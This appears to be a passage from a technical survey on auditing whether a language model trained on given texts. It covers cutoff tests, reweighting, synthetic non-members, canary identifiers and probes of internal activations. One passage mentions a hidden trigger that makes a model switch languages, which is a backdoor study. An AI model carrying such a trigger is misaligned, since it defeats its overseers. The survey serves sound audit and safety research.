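The auditor can check for smoothness by pretending that the cutoff fell in another month, where there should be no jump. A control model with a different cutoff should show no jump at the target model's cutoff. These checks would help detect coincidences such as GPT-4's effect on the vocabulary of papers from March 2023.

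Finding the right date is harder for a closed model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that a developer may have collected one source long before the official cutoff. An auditor who compares texts from just before and just after the cutoff would then be comparing two sets of non-members, even if the developer had used every text from that source up to the collection date. If the developer collected only a quarter of the texts from just before the cutoff, the average jump would be a quarter of its full size. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data is from after the stated cutoff, which also shrinks the jump because some of the later texts may be members.

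For these reasons, a missing jump is weak evidence that a developer did not use a source. A clear jump that remains after the checks is better evidence of use, but only for texts from near that date. Those texts have had little time to spread across the web, so they are probably among the hardest members to detect. The method is better suited to news sites and arXiv, which adds more than 10,000 papers a month, than to crime novels.

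### Reweighting the non-members

An auditor who can't find non-members from the right period can instead give more weight to those that resemble the members. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) defines inclusion in the training data as a treatment and the attack's score as its outcome. Each text has two potential scores, Y(1) if the model trained on it and Y(0) if it did not, and the auditor can observe only one. The aim is to estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over texts like the members.

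The simplest of their estimators is

(1/n₁) Σ Yᵢ over members − (1/n₁) Σ wᵢYᵢ over non-members, with wᵢ = π(xᵢ) / (1 − π(xᵢ)).

Here n₁ is the number of members and π(x) is the probability that a text with features x belongs to the member set. A blind classifier, which can detect a shift, also estimates π and so helps correct the shift.

Suppose 80 of 100 members and 20 of 100 non-members look old, and the rest look new. Old-looking texts score −2.0 and new-looking texts −2.5, whether or not the model trained on them. The members average −2.1 and the non-members −2.4, which looks like a training effect of 0.3. An old-looking text has a membership probability π of 0.8, so its weight π/(1 − π) is 4. A new-looking text has a π of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. The weighted sum for non-members is 20 × 4 × (−2.0) + 80 × 0.25 × (−2.5) = −210. Dividing by the total weight of 100 gives −2.1, the same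 as the members' average, so the false effect disappears.

The estimator relies on three main assumptions:

1. The features capture everything that affects the score and differs between the sets, which word counts may not.
2. The two sets overlap, meaning that every kind of text among the members could also occur among the non-members.
3. Changing one training text has little effect on the model's loss on other texts. The method needs this because all the scores come from a single model.

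WikiMIA badly violates the second assumption, since hardly any page about an event from 2023 resembles one about an event from 2014, and weighting cannot supply the missing texts. The few near-matches receive very large weights, though Even and colleagues cap them at 99 by keeping π between 0.01 and 0.99. Suppose 5 of 500 non-members have a weight of 99 and the others have a weight of 0.1. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is then only about six. An auditor should report this number and use a different classifier or a control model's scores to check whether the weighted sets still differ. If they do, some of the shift remains.

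Even and colleagues also describe an estimator that uses the non-members to predict a text's score from its features, then compares each member's score with the prediction. A "doubly robust" version combines the predictions with the weights. It is consistent if either the predictions or the weights are right, but it still needs overlap.

In a simulation, a linear model had a true AUC of 0.561, but a shift raised the measured AUC to 0.669. The correct weights reduced it to 0.562, but weights learned from the data reduced it only to 0.595, leaving nearly a third of the error. Estimates of the true positive rate were less reliable. At a 20% false positive rate, the true value was 0.24, but even the correct weights gave 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between repetitions. Estimates at a 1% false positive rate would depend on still fewer texts.

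In a test on text, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on a random half of the titles of press statements from Biden's White House. The loss attack had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from Trump's second term, but about 0.6 when they were the held-out Biden titles. Reweighting the Trump titles also gave an AUC of about 0.6, which is encouraging, although the result probably depends on the small number of Trump titles that resemble Biden titles.

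In tests of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, reweighting MIMIR's filtered texts removed most of the apparent signal on arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central, where filtering had caused large shifts, and changed little on Wikipedia and web pages. Randomized tests of Pythia are consistent with this result. But the GitHub set has only 268 non-members, and each test uses a fifth of them, about 54. The standard error of the AUC is therefore about 0.056 even before weighting, so the test could easily miss a weak signal.

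### Synthetic non-members

Another option is to generate texts that the target cannot have trained on. For example, to test a model on published essays, an author could have a language model write new ones in the same style. The new essays must be so similar to the originals that only training on the originals could explain a difference in scores.

Simple prompting produces text that is easy to distinguish from the originals. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, had GPT-4 paraphrase suspect texts. A word-count classifier separated the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.762, partly because GPT-4 overuses words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". A small GPT-2-style classifier trained from scratch reached 0.990.

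They therefore trained a generator on some of the suspect author's own text. They cut the texts into snippets, shuffled them, and taught the generator to continue a snippet from its beginning. It then wrote new endings for snippets that it had not trained on. This reduced the difference but did not remove it, so they added a correction with two classifiers:

1. Train a classifier to separate real from generated text, using only the text.
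2. Train another on the text together with membership scores from the target, such as its loss and Min-K%.
3. Test whether the classifier with the scores does better on held-out texts.

Zhao and colleagues argue that any advantage in the last step must come from membership, and they report high detection rates with few false positives. Their argument holds only if the text-only classifier captures everything the target's scores reveal about how the text was written. A large language model's token probabilities help identify machine-written text, and a small classifier may well miss some of the information they contain. The scores would then help distinguish real essays from generated ones even if the target had trained on neither.

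To test for this, the auditor repeats all three steps with a control model's scores in place of the target's. If those scores also improve the classification, part of the advantage comes from the generator's style.

### Combining many weak signals

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection of texts, such as an author's whole blog, rather than on one particular text. The auditor needs the suspect collection and a held-out collection from the same distribution. In the version for language models, the auditor computes several attack scores for every text, uses part of each collection to learn a weighted sum of the scores, and tests whether the average sum differs between the remaining parts. Puerto and colleagues combine paragraph scores on the same principle.

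Averaging can make a very weak signal significant. If two sets of n texts differ by δ standard deviations in their average score, the test statistic is approximately

z = δ√(n/2).

With δ = 0.05, a single score has an AUC of only 0.514. With 100 texts per side, z is 0.35, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 10,000 per side, z is 3.5, and a value that large would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 tests.

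But the formula is the same whether the 0.05 comes from training or from a slight difference in style. More texts reduce the random error but not the bias, so any bias eventually becomes statistically significant. An auditor with 10,000 texts per side cannot rely on a blind test with 500, which would usually miss an AUC of 0.514. The blind test should use at least as many texts as the main test. It also helps to calculate how much hidden bias would overturn the result. In this example, a bias of 0.027 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUC of 0.508, would bring z below the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645.

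A large bias can also produce a false positive with very few texts. Banaei and colleagues tested collections of 13 arXiv papers that the model had not trained on, using Stack Exchange posts as non-members. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. When the comparison was fair, 13 matched pairs gave a reliable result.

Zhao and colleagues found that dataset inference can give false positives even when all the texts come from one author's blog. They randomly divided the posts into three groups, fine-tuned Pythia on one, and ran the test on the other two, which the model had not trained on. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with 10 to 25, so the test wrongly indicated training every time. A text classifier separated the same two groups with AUCs between 0.520 and 0.586. They conclude that even randomly chosen posts from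 one author are not similar enough for the test.

A more likely explanation is that the test treated passages from the same post as independent when they are correlated, like passages from the same book in BookMIA. With m passages per post and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the test assumes. For m = 25 and ρ = 0.2, that factor is 5.8, which raises an intended 5% false positive rate to about 25%. The auditor can avoid this by averaging the passage scores within each post, or by reshuffling whole posts, as for a blind baseline.

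The random split also has to happen before anyone chooses which texts to publish. An author who offers rejected drafts as the held-out set is comparing polished writing with unpolished writing. Zhao and colleagues add that a dishonest accuser could deliberately choose a dissimilar held-out set.

### Whether a false positive rate can be known

Zhang and colleagues argue that none of these corrections can *prove* that a production model trained on a given text. A proof needs a known false positive rate, which they define by imagining that the developer had collected the text x and then removed it before training:

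FPR = the probability, over models f trained without x, that the attack flags x under f.

Measuring this rate would require training many versions of the model without x. As with shadow models, an outsider cannot do this for a commercial model. An auditor can measure the share of *other* non-members that the attack flags under the one released model, but that is a different quantity.

In their example, models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x in half of all training runs and a loss of 1 in the other half, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. An attack that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other non-members, so its false positive rate appears to be zero, even though it is 50% for x.

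Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives does not solve the problem, because publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list and could equally have drawn "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign the published name a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing Harry Potter with Leo Osborne across the whole web and training the model again.

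An accused developer can make a similar argument with real texts. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks often flag non-members that resemble a member. The developer could show a court how often the auditor's attack makes this mistake on texts similar to the one in dispute.

The example of x depends on variation between training runs, which may be small in practice. For texts that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted, the difference between two official OLMo 2 runs had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 per token. Counting both texts in a pair, this amounts to about an eighth of the variance in the effect they were measuring. Where the training recipe and data are public, an auditor can also train a few models without the text and estimate the false positive rate directly. This does not help with a closed model, and it does not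 remove the effect of related texts.

Another reply is to make a weaker claim, as Even et al. do. They estimate an average effect over many texts and state the assumptions this requires, as epidemiologists do when they can't run a randomized trial. Such an estimate can be good evidence about a collection if it passes the placebo tests and only an implausibly large bias could explain it. It doesn't provide a false positive rate for a particular book.

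Zhang and colleagues propose that the owner make a random choice before publication. A newspaper could hide a randomly drawn identifier in an article's web page, where only crawlers are likely to read it, and later rank it among all the possible identifiers by the model's loss. If the model did not train on the identifier and nothing else in its training data depended on the choice, each possible identifier was equally likely to be the real one. The probability that the real one ranks in the top k of N is then at most k/N. With 1,000 possible identifiers, treating a place in the top ten as evidence of training gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. The test does not require training another model.

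Watermarks use the same principle, with a random key that slightly changes word choice throughout a text. Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that is not in its prompt, because they assume this would almost never happen by chance. Extraction is the only one of these methods that can be used on texts already published, but it finds only strongly memorized passages, and the model may have learned them from a quotation elsewhere.

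A single hidden identifier would often go undetected, since even copyright traps that appeared ten times were hard to recognize. But a publisher can combine the ranks from many articles without accumulating bias, because it drew each identifier independently. If the model had not been trained on the articles, the real identifiers would on average rank exactly halfway down their lists. Suppose training gives each one only a 51.4% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen alternative, the same weak signal as in the earlier example. Over 10,000 articles, the average rank would be nearly five standard errors better than halfway, and differences in date or style could not explain that gap.

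## Testing whether internal activations carry a membership signal

An auditor who has a model's weights can examine its internal activations as well as its token probabilities. At each token, every layer produces a vector of activations, usually several thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer. Training on a text could leave a trace in these vectors that isn't visible in the loss. Researchers look for such a trace with probes, but a probe can separate members from non-members for many reasons unrelated to the model's training.

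### How a probe works and why it is easily misled

A membership probe takes four steps:

1. Run every member and non-member through the model and save the activation vector h at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
2. On part of the texts, fit a logistic regression, P(member) = σ(w·h + b). Here w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability.
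3. Compute the AUC on the remaining texts.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

A loss attack reduces each text to one number without using the labels, so a difference between the two sets affects the attack only if it makes one set easier to predict. A probe has thousands of weights, all fitted to the labels, so it can exploit any difference that the activations encode. Suppose the members describe events of 2015, the non-members describe events of 2024, and both are equally hard for the model to predict. The loss attack then has an AUC of 0.5, but a probe could come close to 1 by detecting the difference in dates.

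Activations encode a text's date, topic and style, and whether the people in it are famous, because these help the model predict the next word. A probe is therefore much like a strong blind baseline that uses a pretrained encoder, except that the encoder is the target model. If members and non-members differ in distribution, the probe will probably beat a classifier based on word counts, even if the model trained on neither set. Classifiers that use attention patterns, such as *AttenMIA* (2026), have the same weakness, because attention also depends on what a text is about.

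Some of this information is present even in untrained networks. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used linear probes to decode a signal injected into a network's activations. In networks with random weights, the probes were right 20.6% to 28.9% of the time on new texts with numbered sentences but only 11.1% to 12.2% of the time without the numbers, so their accuracy depended partly on the layout of the text.

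### The first probe studies

In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on randomly assigned membership labels instead of the labels of a post-hoc set. They collected texts that the model could not have trained on, or had ChatGPT write some, and randomly labelled half of them members. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on that half, trained the probe on the copy's activations, and then applied it to the original model. Since the labels were random, the probe could not learn from them that old texts are members.

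The probe's evaluation still used sets split by date. On WikiMIA, the probe's AUC was 0.698 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.681 for OPT-6.7B, compared with 0.655 and 0.658 for the best other attack. On ArXivMIA, the set introduced with the probe, the version of the probe that used ChatGPT's texts reached 0.592 for TinyLLaMA-1.1B and 0.603 for OpenLLaMA-13B. A classifier that only counts words scores 0.596 on ArXivMIA, so neither result is evidence of membership.

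The shift could also affect the results through the choice of settings. Liu and colleagues chose the layer and the learning rate on a fifth of each benchmark, where the membership labels still follow the date. They also compared nine ways of presenting a text to TinyLLaMA. The AUC was 0.543 for the text alone and 0.592 when they added a question about whether the statement was correct.

The most informative test used a model whose developers had deliberately put benchmark questions into the training data once or twice. The probe reached 0.540 on medical questions and 0.519 on common-sense questions. With about 800 test questions per side, the standard error is 0.014, so the first result is nearly three standard errors above chance and the second is a little over one. Both scores are far lower than those on the date-split sets.

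*LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano et al., 2024) dropped the fine-tuned copy and fitted probes directly to the benchmark labels. It averaged the activations over each text, trained a small neural network at every layer on 80% of the texts, and reported the layer with the highest AUC. On WikiMIA, that AUC was 0.99, about the same as a blind baseline's. On the set that compares all of RedPajama's arXiv papers with papers from March 2023, it was 0.93, far above the 0.684 that the paper cites for a blind baseline. This larger margin is no better as evidence of membership, because the model's activations can reflect many signs of a paper's age that a simple text rule misses.

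The probes' performance by layer suggests the same conclusion. In the Pythia models, probes did best on date-split sets at around layers 3 to 5, where activations are still close to the individual words, and did best on MIMIR at deeper layers. This is only weak evidence, because in GPT-Neo deeper layers were better on both kinds of set.

The next table compares the probes on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with the word-count classifier of Meeus and colleagues, under MIMIR's two overlap filters.

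| Source | Word counts, mild filter | Probe, mild filter | Word counts, strict filter | Probe, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.660 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.570 | 0.580 | 0.690 |
| arXiv | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.730 | 0.800 |
| PubMed Central | 0.508 | 0.580 | 0.783 | 0.980 |
| Generated mathematics | 0.499 | 0.600 | 0.799 | 0.950 |
| GitHub | 0.679 | 0.770 | 0.860 | 0.930 |

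The probe is better than word counts at exploiting the shift that the strict filter introduces. With the mild filter, word counts are close to chance except on GitHub, yet the probe scores between 0.57 and 0.60.

Part of that excess comes from reporting the best layer. With 200 test texts per side, one AUC has a standard error of 0.029, and the highest of 36 independent chance results would average about 0.56. But neighbouring layers are similar, and Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues averaged over three random splits, so the inflation is probably only a few hundredths. The rest could be a real trace of training or a difference left by the filter. A control model not trained on the Pile would help to distinguish the two, but all their text models, both Pythia and GPT-Neo, had trained on it.

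The evaluation of a more recent method shows how a set can be confounded even when word counts would not reveal it. In *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), the auditor changes the model's weights slightly to raise the loss on one question and answer, then measures how far the activations move. A classifier trained on these measurements reached AUCs from 0.90 to 0.9998. The members were true answers to factual questions, on which the researchers had fine-tuned the models. The non-members were either facts from after the model's training or plausible but wrong answers.

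Such a classifier may be detecting whether an answer is true. A language model can separate the right answer for the capital of France, "Paris", from a wrong one, "Lyon", whether or not it trained on that question, but a method based on word counts cannot. Ranjan and colleagues describe the two sets as coming from the same distribution because their formats and subjects match. Running the same procedure on the models before fine-tuning would show how much of the AUC comes from truth and date.

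### Dai and colleagues' probes and their controls

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used more careful controls than the earlier studies. They trained linear probes at every layer of two released models. For Qwen2-7B, they used WikiMIA-2024-Hard, which pairs old and new summaries of the same Wikipedia articles. For Tulu 3, whose post-training data is public, they compared conversations that the developers had included with ones left out, drawing both from the Aya and WildChat collections.

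| Model and texts | Highest AUC in the middle layers | AUC at the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, WikiMIA-2024-Hard | 0.78 (around layer 20) | not reported as a number |
| Tulu 3, Aya | 0.543 | 0.553 |
| Tulu 3, WildChat | 0.570 | 0.605 |

The probes score much higher where dates separate members from non-members. The Tulu 3 comparison is closer to a random split, though only if the developers left conversations out at random. Because post-training comes last, its texts should be easier to detect than pretraining texts. If the probes measured only membership, one would therefore expect them to score higher on the Tulu 3 comparison than where dates separate the two groups.

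The possible labelling errors in WikiMIA-2024-Hard give another reason to doubt the 0.78. They should lower the score of a probe that detects membership, but not of one that detects age, because which version of a summary is newer doesn't depend on what the model trained on. Dai and colleagues also cite an AUC of only 0.506 for Min-K%++ on this set.

#### The shuffled-label control

To check their procedure, Dai and colleagues retrained their probes after randomly reassigning the membership labels, and required the AUC to stay at chance. With thousands of weights and a few hundred texts, a probe can fit random labels perfectly on the texts it trained on. But if its AUC on held-out texts is also above 0.5, information has leaked from those texts, for instance because the evaluator used them to choose the layer. The check finds this kind of leak only if every shuffled run repeats the whole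 procedure, including the choice of layer.

Shuffling the labels cannot reveal a distribution shift, because it breaks the link between labels and dates as well as any link between labels and training. Suppose 500 texts from 2015 are labelled members and 500 from 2024 are labelled non-members. A probe that recognizes the year perfectly scores 1 with these labels. After shuffling, each label covers about 250 texts from each year, and the same probe scores about 0.5. It therefore passes the control even though it detects only the year.

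The evaluator should report the spread of the shuffled runs as well as their average. Dai and colleagues tried probes on Tulu 2 with olympiad problems split randomly into 32 members and 32 non-members. Before they fine-tuned the model on the members, the AUC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across the layers, while the shuffled control stayed near 0.50. After fine-tuning, the range was 0.30 to 0.55. With so few texts, the standard error is 0.073, so 0.29 is almost three standard errors below chance, but it is also the lowest of many layers. They drew no conclusion from these probes.

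#### The word-count control

Dai and colleagues also required a probe to beat a blind classifier that used TF-IDF word weights and surface statistics. On WikiMIA-2024-Hard, the probe beat the classifier by a wide margin. The activations therefore contain more information about the labels than those features do, but the extra information may still be about dates.

Suppose each new summary names a different recently elected mayor. A word-count classifier can't use these names, because a name it learns from one training text doesn't appear in the test texts. But a language model can represent all of these names similarly, as unfamiliar people, and the mayors of 2016 as familiar ones. A probe can separate the sets using that one feature, even on names it wasn't trained on.

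*Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about who wrote a text, used a broader set of baselines: short runs of characters, single words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics, and a probe on the average of the model's input embeddings, the vectors for individual tokens before any layer has processed them. The last baseline separates what the tokens carry on their own from what the layers add. The study also made its comparisons at a fixed layer, two thirds of the way through the network, which avoids the bias from choosing the best one. But a token's embedding is the same in every context, so the embedding baseline too would miss much of what a model can infer about a text's age. The closest blind comparison is the same probe on another model of similar ability.

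### Decodable and used information

A probe could succeed because training put more information about a text into the activations, or because training changed how the model turns activations into predictions. Dai and colleagues try to separate these explanations by using measures that concern the text's next token instead of predicting the membership label. They then compare the results for members and non-members.

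At each layer ℓ, they calculate the loss on the actual next token in three ways:

- The null loss comes from a classifier that knows only how common each token is.
- The probe loss comes from a linear classifier trained to predict the next token from the activations at layer ℓ.
- The readout loss comes from applying the model's own output matrix to those activations, as if layer ℓ were the last. This technique is called the logit lens.

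They then define

decodable information D(ℓ) = null loss − probe loss,

used information U(ℓ) = null loss − readout loss,

and the gap G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ). As an invented example, let the null loss be 5.0 nats, the probe loss 3.2 and the readout loss 4.0. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Then D is 1.8, U is 1.0 and G is 0.8, so a linear classifier can recover more about the next token than the model's output matrix can at that layer.

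"Used" is slightly too strong a word, because the readout is the model's real prediction only at the last layer. At an earlier layer, it shows what the output matrix could extract if the model stopped there. A low U may therefore mean that later layers still have to convert the information into a form the matrix can read. D is also limited, because a linear probe may miss information stored in a more complicated way.

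Fitting a readout can itself create a difference between members and non-members. Dai and colleagues tried the tuned lens, which learns a separate conversion for each layer. At layer 0, where the activations contain little information about membership, it produced a difference of 0.196 nats. This is about as large as the main effects in their study, so they preferred the logit lens.

### Difference-in-differences on activations

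Members and non-members can have different D or U before the evaluator trains the model on anything. Dai and colleagues therefore measure each quantity before and after training. For a score X, they calculate

DiD[X] = (average change in X for members) − (average change in X for non-members).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that U falls from 1.0 to 0.7 for members and from 1.2 to 0.7 for non-members. The two groups now have the same U, but DiD[U] is −0.3 − (−0.5) = +0.2. Training reduced the readout for both groups, but less for members, and comparing the groups only after training would have missed this difference.

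DiD removes any fixed difference between the sets, but not a difference in how they respond to training. If training a model on mathematics changes the measured signal more for newer problems than for older ones, DiD will be nonzero even if neither set was in the training data. Random assignment balances such differences on average, and the olympiad problems in the study were split randomly. The other mathematics set had 150 problems from the American competition AIME, 30 from each year from 2021 to 2025, with 120 members and 30 non-members. Those numbers suggest that the non-members were all the problems from a single year. If so, the AIME results depend on the assumption that both sets would respond to training in the same way, which the olympiad results don't need.

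Dai and colleagues compared two ways of changing Tulu 2. Ordinary fine-tuning on the members raised both D and U more for members than for non-members, and the differences grew with more passes over the data. The other method, an attack called ADRA, uses reinforcement learning to make a fine-tuned model reconstruct suspect texts. It lowered U for both groups, but less for members. In the stronger version, ADRA+, DiD[U] reached 0.18 nats at the last layer on AIME and 0.20 on the olympiad problems, while DiD[D] showed no comparable change.

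They conclude that the attack mainly changes how information already in the model is read out. The olympiad result supports this for the model they tested, using 32 members and 32 non-members in each run. However, ADRA+ also receives a membership guess from Min-K%++, which had an AUC of 0.78 on AIME and 0.60 on the olympiad problems. The attack may therefore create some of the difference between members and non-members by treating likely members differently during its own training.

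The same study shows that the loss can fail to reveal membership. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks only the final answer. They mixed 64 members into 640 training problems and kept 64 others out. The loss on the written solutions rose equally for members and non-members, by 0.56 nats, and its AUC stayed at 0.49. With ordinary fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.66 after one pass and 0.91 after two.

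The model's behaviour appeared to change for member problems. Its accuracy on them rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on the other problems fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The gap after training was 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.9). This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the way the training worked, since the reward never depended on the wording of the solution. Detecting such training may require testing answers instead of text.

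### Activation patching and steering

In activation patching, researchers run two versions of a model on the same text, copy one layer's activations from the first version into the second, and let the second finish its computation. Any change in its output must come from the copied activations. Dai and colleagues did this in both directions between the base model and the model after the reinforcement-learning attack.

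Suppose, for example, that the attack creates a member-specific difference of 0.20 nats in the output loss. Copying the attacked model's layer-20 activations into the base model produces a difference of 0.16 nats, or 80% of the effect. Copying the base model's layer-20 activations into the attacked model leaves 0.04 nats, or 20%. The first ratio minus the second is +0.6, so most of the effect is already present at layer 20. If the effect arose only in later layers, this difference would be close to −1.

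At layer 8, the 95% intervals were −1.20 to −0.63 on the olympiad problems and −1.41 to −0.48 on AIME, so the effect arises later. At layer 20, the interval on the olympiad problems was 0.31 to 0.93, so most of the effect there arises between the two layers. The AIME interval at layer 20 was −3.04 to 0.59, which Dai and colleagues attribute to a denominator close to zero. That denominator is the total effect that the patching is meant to locate, so the AIME effect itself is uncertain.

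Patching provides causal evidence that a probe cannot, because it shows at which depth a difference between two versions of a model starts to affect the output. To attribute that difference to membership, researchers have to rely on how they chose the members and trained the two versions, since patching alone can't establish it.

Dai and colleagues used steering to test a single direction, the difference between the average layer-24 activations of members and non-members after fine-tuning. They added this difference to the activations of other texts. The direction was stable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between repeated estimates, but adding it had little effect on what the model produced. Adding it at one layer gave an attack AUC of only 0.56, which was not significant, and adding it at four layers gave 0.60. By the last layer, only about 5% of the added component remained,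 compared with 75% for random directions.

### Three claims that need different tests

A high probe AUC is often taken as support for several claims at once. The table separates them.

| Claim | Evidence that it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations separate the two sets. | An AUC on held-out texts, outside the range of the shuffled-label runs |
| They do so because the model trained on these texts. | Random assignment, or a control model and the assumptions that come with it |
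| The model uses the difference. | An intervention on the activations that changes the relevant output |

A probe by itself tests only whether activations separate members from non-members. Dai and colleagues' result of 0.78 is good evidence of this separation, but poor evidence that training on the texts caused it. Their difference-in-differences analysis of randomly assigned problems is much better evidence about cause, although it concerns fine-tuning they did themselves.

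Whether a probe can separate members from non-members does not establish whether the model uses a membership signal. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a hidden trigger makes a model switch to French. Probes trained on ordinary French text did not detect the upcoming switch at layers 17 to 26, although interventions at those layers showed that the output depended on the trigger's signal. The model carried the information in a form those probes could not read. A probe could miss a membership signal for the same reason.

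"Use" also has two meanings that an evaluator should keep apart. A model may predict a text better because it trained on it, yet be unable to answer correctly when asked whether it recognizes the text. To test its answers, the evaluator has to ask about randomly assigned members and non-members, because otherwise a model that answers "yes" for every famous passage will appear to recognize its training data. *Represented but misread* probes the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so one can compare what the activations contain with what the model answers. Its main finding, stated in its title, is that post-training changes the readout from activations to answer.

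### Familiarity with a text, an entity or a topic

Even a signal caused by training may not be specific to the text under test. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in several successive stages, each on a dataset about different entities, then asked questions about these entities in a format not used in fine-tuning. The activations were ordered along a line by how recently the model had trained on each entity. Probes could also distinguish entities from different stages, including 1,600 entities per stage that were not used to train the probes.

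This signal clearly comes from training, because the researchers controlled the training order. But the model had never trained on the test questions. The probes detected how recently the model had encountered the entity, and a membership probe could do the same. It would then score a new article about a much-discussed politician as a member, and a training article about an obscure village as a non-member.

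An evaluator can separate the two by assigning entities and texts at random in turn. Suppose the evaluator invents 500 people and writes four short biographies of each. Chance selects 250 of the people, and for each of them it selects two of the four biographies for training. This permits two comparisons:

- The included and the omitted biographies of the same 250 people differ only in whether the model trained on that text. A probe that separates them detects familiarity with the text.
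- The omitted biographies of the 250 selected people and the biographies of the other 250 are all new to the model. A probe that separates them detects familiarity with the person.

The biographies of one person should not repeat whole sentences, or near-duplicates will make the first comparison less clear. The same design works with topics in place of people. Topic familiarity can have a stronger effect than membership. In the OLMo 2 experiment with randomly inserted documents, training on other arXiv papers raised a paper's log-probability more than training on the paper itself did.

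### An ordered protocol

The steps below begin with those that can prevent the evaluator from misreading all the later results. The evaluator should choose the layer, the method of combining tokens and the classifier in advance, or select them using a separate set of texts.

1. **Randomized labels.** Let chance decide which texts are members, through a developer's random split, inserted texts or fine-tuning. If this is impossible, the later steps can only narrow down the explanations. In either case, run the whole procedure many times with shuffled labels to find the range of AUCs that chance produces.
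2. **Blind baseline.** Give strong text classifiers the same texts and the same training and test parts. Include character runs, a separate encoder and the model's input embeddings.
3. **Near-duplicate check.** Search the training data for altered copies of both members and non-members, and report the results separately for texts with and without them. Keep all versions of a text on the same side of the probe's own train-test split.
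4. **Control model.** Train a new probe, by the same procedure, on the activations of a model that trained on neither set. The evaluator cannot simply reuse the target's probe, because the numbers in the two models' activations have different meanings.
5. **Unseen-domain test.** Freeze the probe and apply it to another kind of text with randomly assigned members.
6. **Intervention.** Change the activations along the probe's direction and measure whether the model's output changes more for members than for non-members. Repeat with random directions of the same size.

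A probe can pass the unseen-domain test without detecting membership. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a probe prepared for WikiMIA had an AUC of 0.518 on ArXivMIA, compared with 0.571 for one prepared for ArXivMIA. The probe prepared for ArXivMIA reached 0.732 on WikiMIA. But members are older than non-members in both sets, so a probe that responds to age would also transfer. Transfer is evidence of a membership signal only if the new set has no shift between members and non-members, or at least not the same one. Shi and colleagues' matched sets would be a better test for OLMo 2.

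As *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* points out, a frozen probe's failure on new text does not show that the activations lack the information. The model may represent it along a different direction in the new text. The evaluator can check this by training a fresh probe on the new domain.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 old articles from a magazine as suspected members and 1,000 recent articles from the same magazine as non-members. The auditor also obtains a second group of 2,000 articles, which the developer had randomly split between the training data and a held-out set. The procedure scores every article with a probe that was not trained on that article.

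| Test | Old against recent articles | Randomly divided articles |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, 95% of runs | 0.47–0.53 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Blind baseline | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the control model | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Probe on the target model | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Most outside auditors would have only the results in the left column. The shuffled runs rule out a faulty procedure, and 0.78 is far outside their range, so the target's activations separate the two sets. The blind baseline shows that the texts differ. An auditor with only these results might attribute the remaining 0.16 to membership.

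The control model rules out that interpretation, because a probe on its activations reaches 0.75 even though the model trained on neither set. This is in effect a second, much stronger blind baseline, and it shows that the first, at 0.62, missed most of the shift between the sets. A probe can therefore get nearly all of the separation from the texts themselves, without the model having trained on them.

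As with the blind baseline, subtracting the control's AUC from the target's doesn't measure the membership signal. Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference of 0.03 may be more than noise. But it could arise because the target is a better model or because its training data covers the magazine's subjects more fully. The small difference doesn't rule out a real membership signal either. The auditor can conclude that the probe distinguishes old articles from recent ones, and that this test provides no good evidence that the model trained on the old articles.

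The right column has a much lower AUC but supports a stronger conclusion. The blind baseline and the control are at chance, as expected after random assignment, while the target's AUC of 0.57 is more than five standard errors above chance. If the near-duplicate check finds no problems, the auditor can say that training on the articles left a trace in the activations, though one far too weak to identify a particular article as a member.

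To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, the auditor removes it from the activations. Each activation vector h becomes h − (u·h)u, where u is the direction scaled to length 1. Before the removal, the average loss is 0.020 lower on the randomly chosen members than on the non-members. Removing the probe's direction reduces this gap to 0.008, while removing any one of 100 random directions leaves the gap between 0.019 and 0.021. The model's predictions for its training articles therefore depend partly on the probe's direction.

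Finally, the auditor asks the model whether each article was in its training data. The model answers "yes" for 54% of members and 53% of non-members. The standard error of that difference is about two percentage points, so there is no sign that the trace affects these answers, even though it affects the model's predictions.
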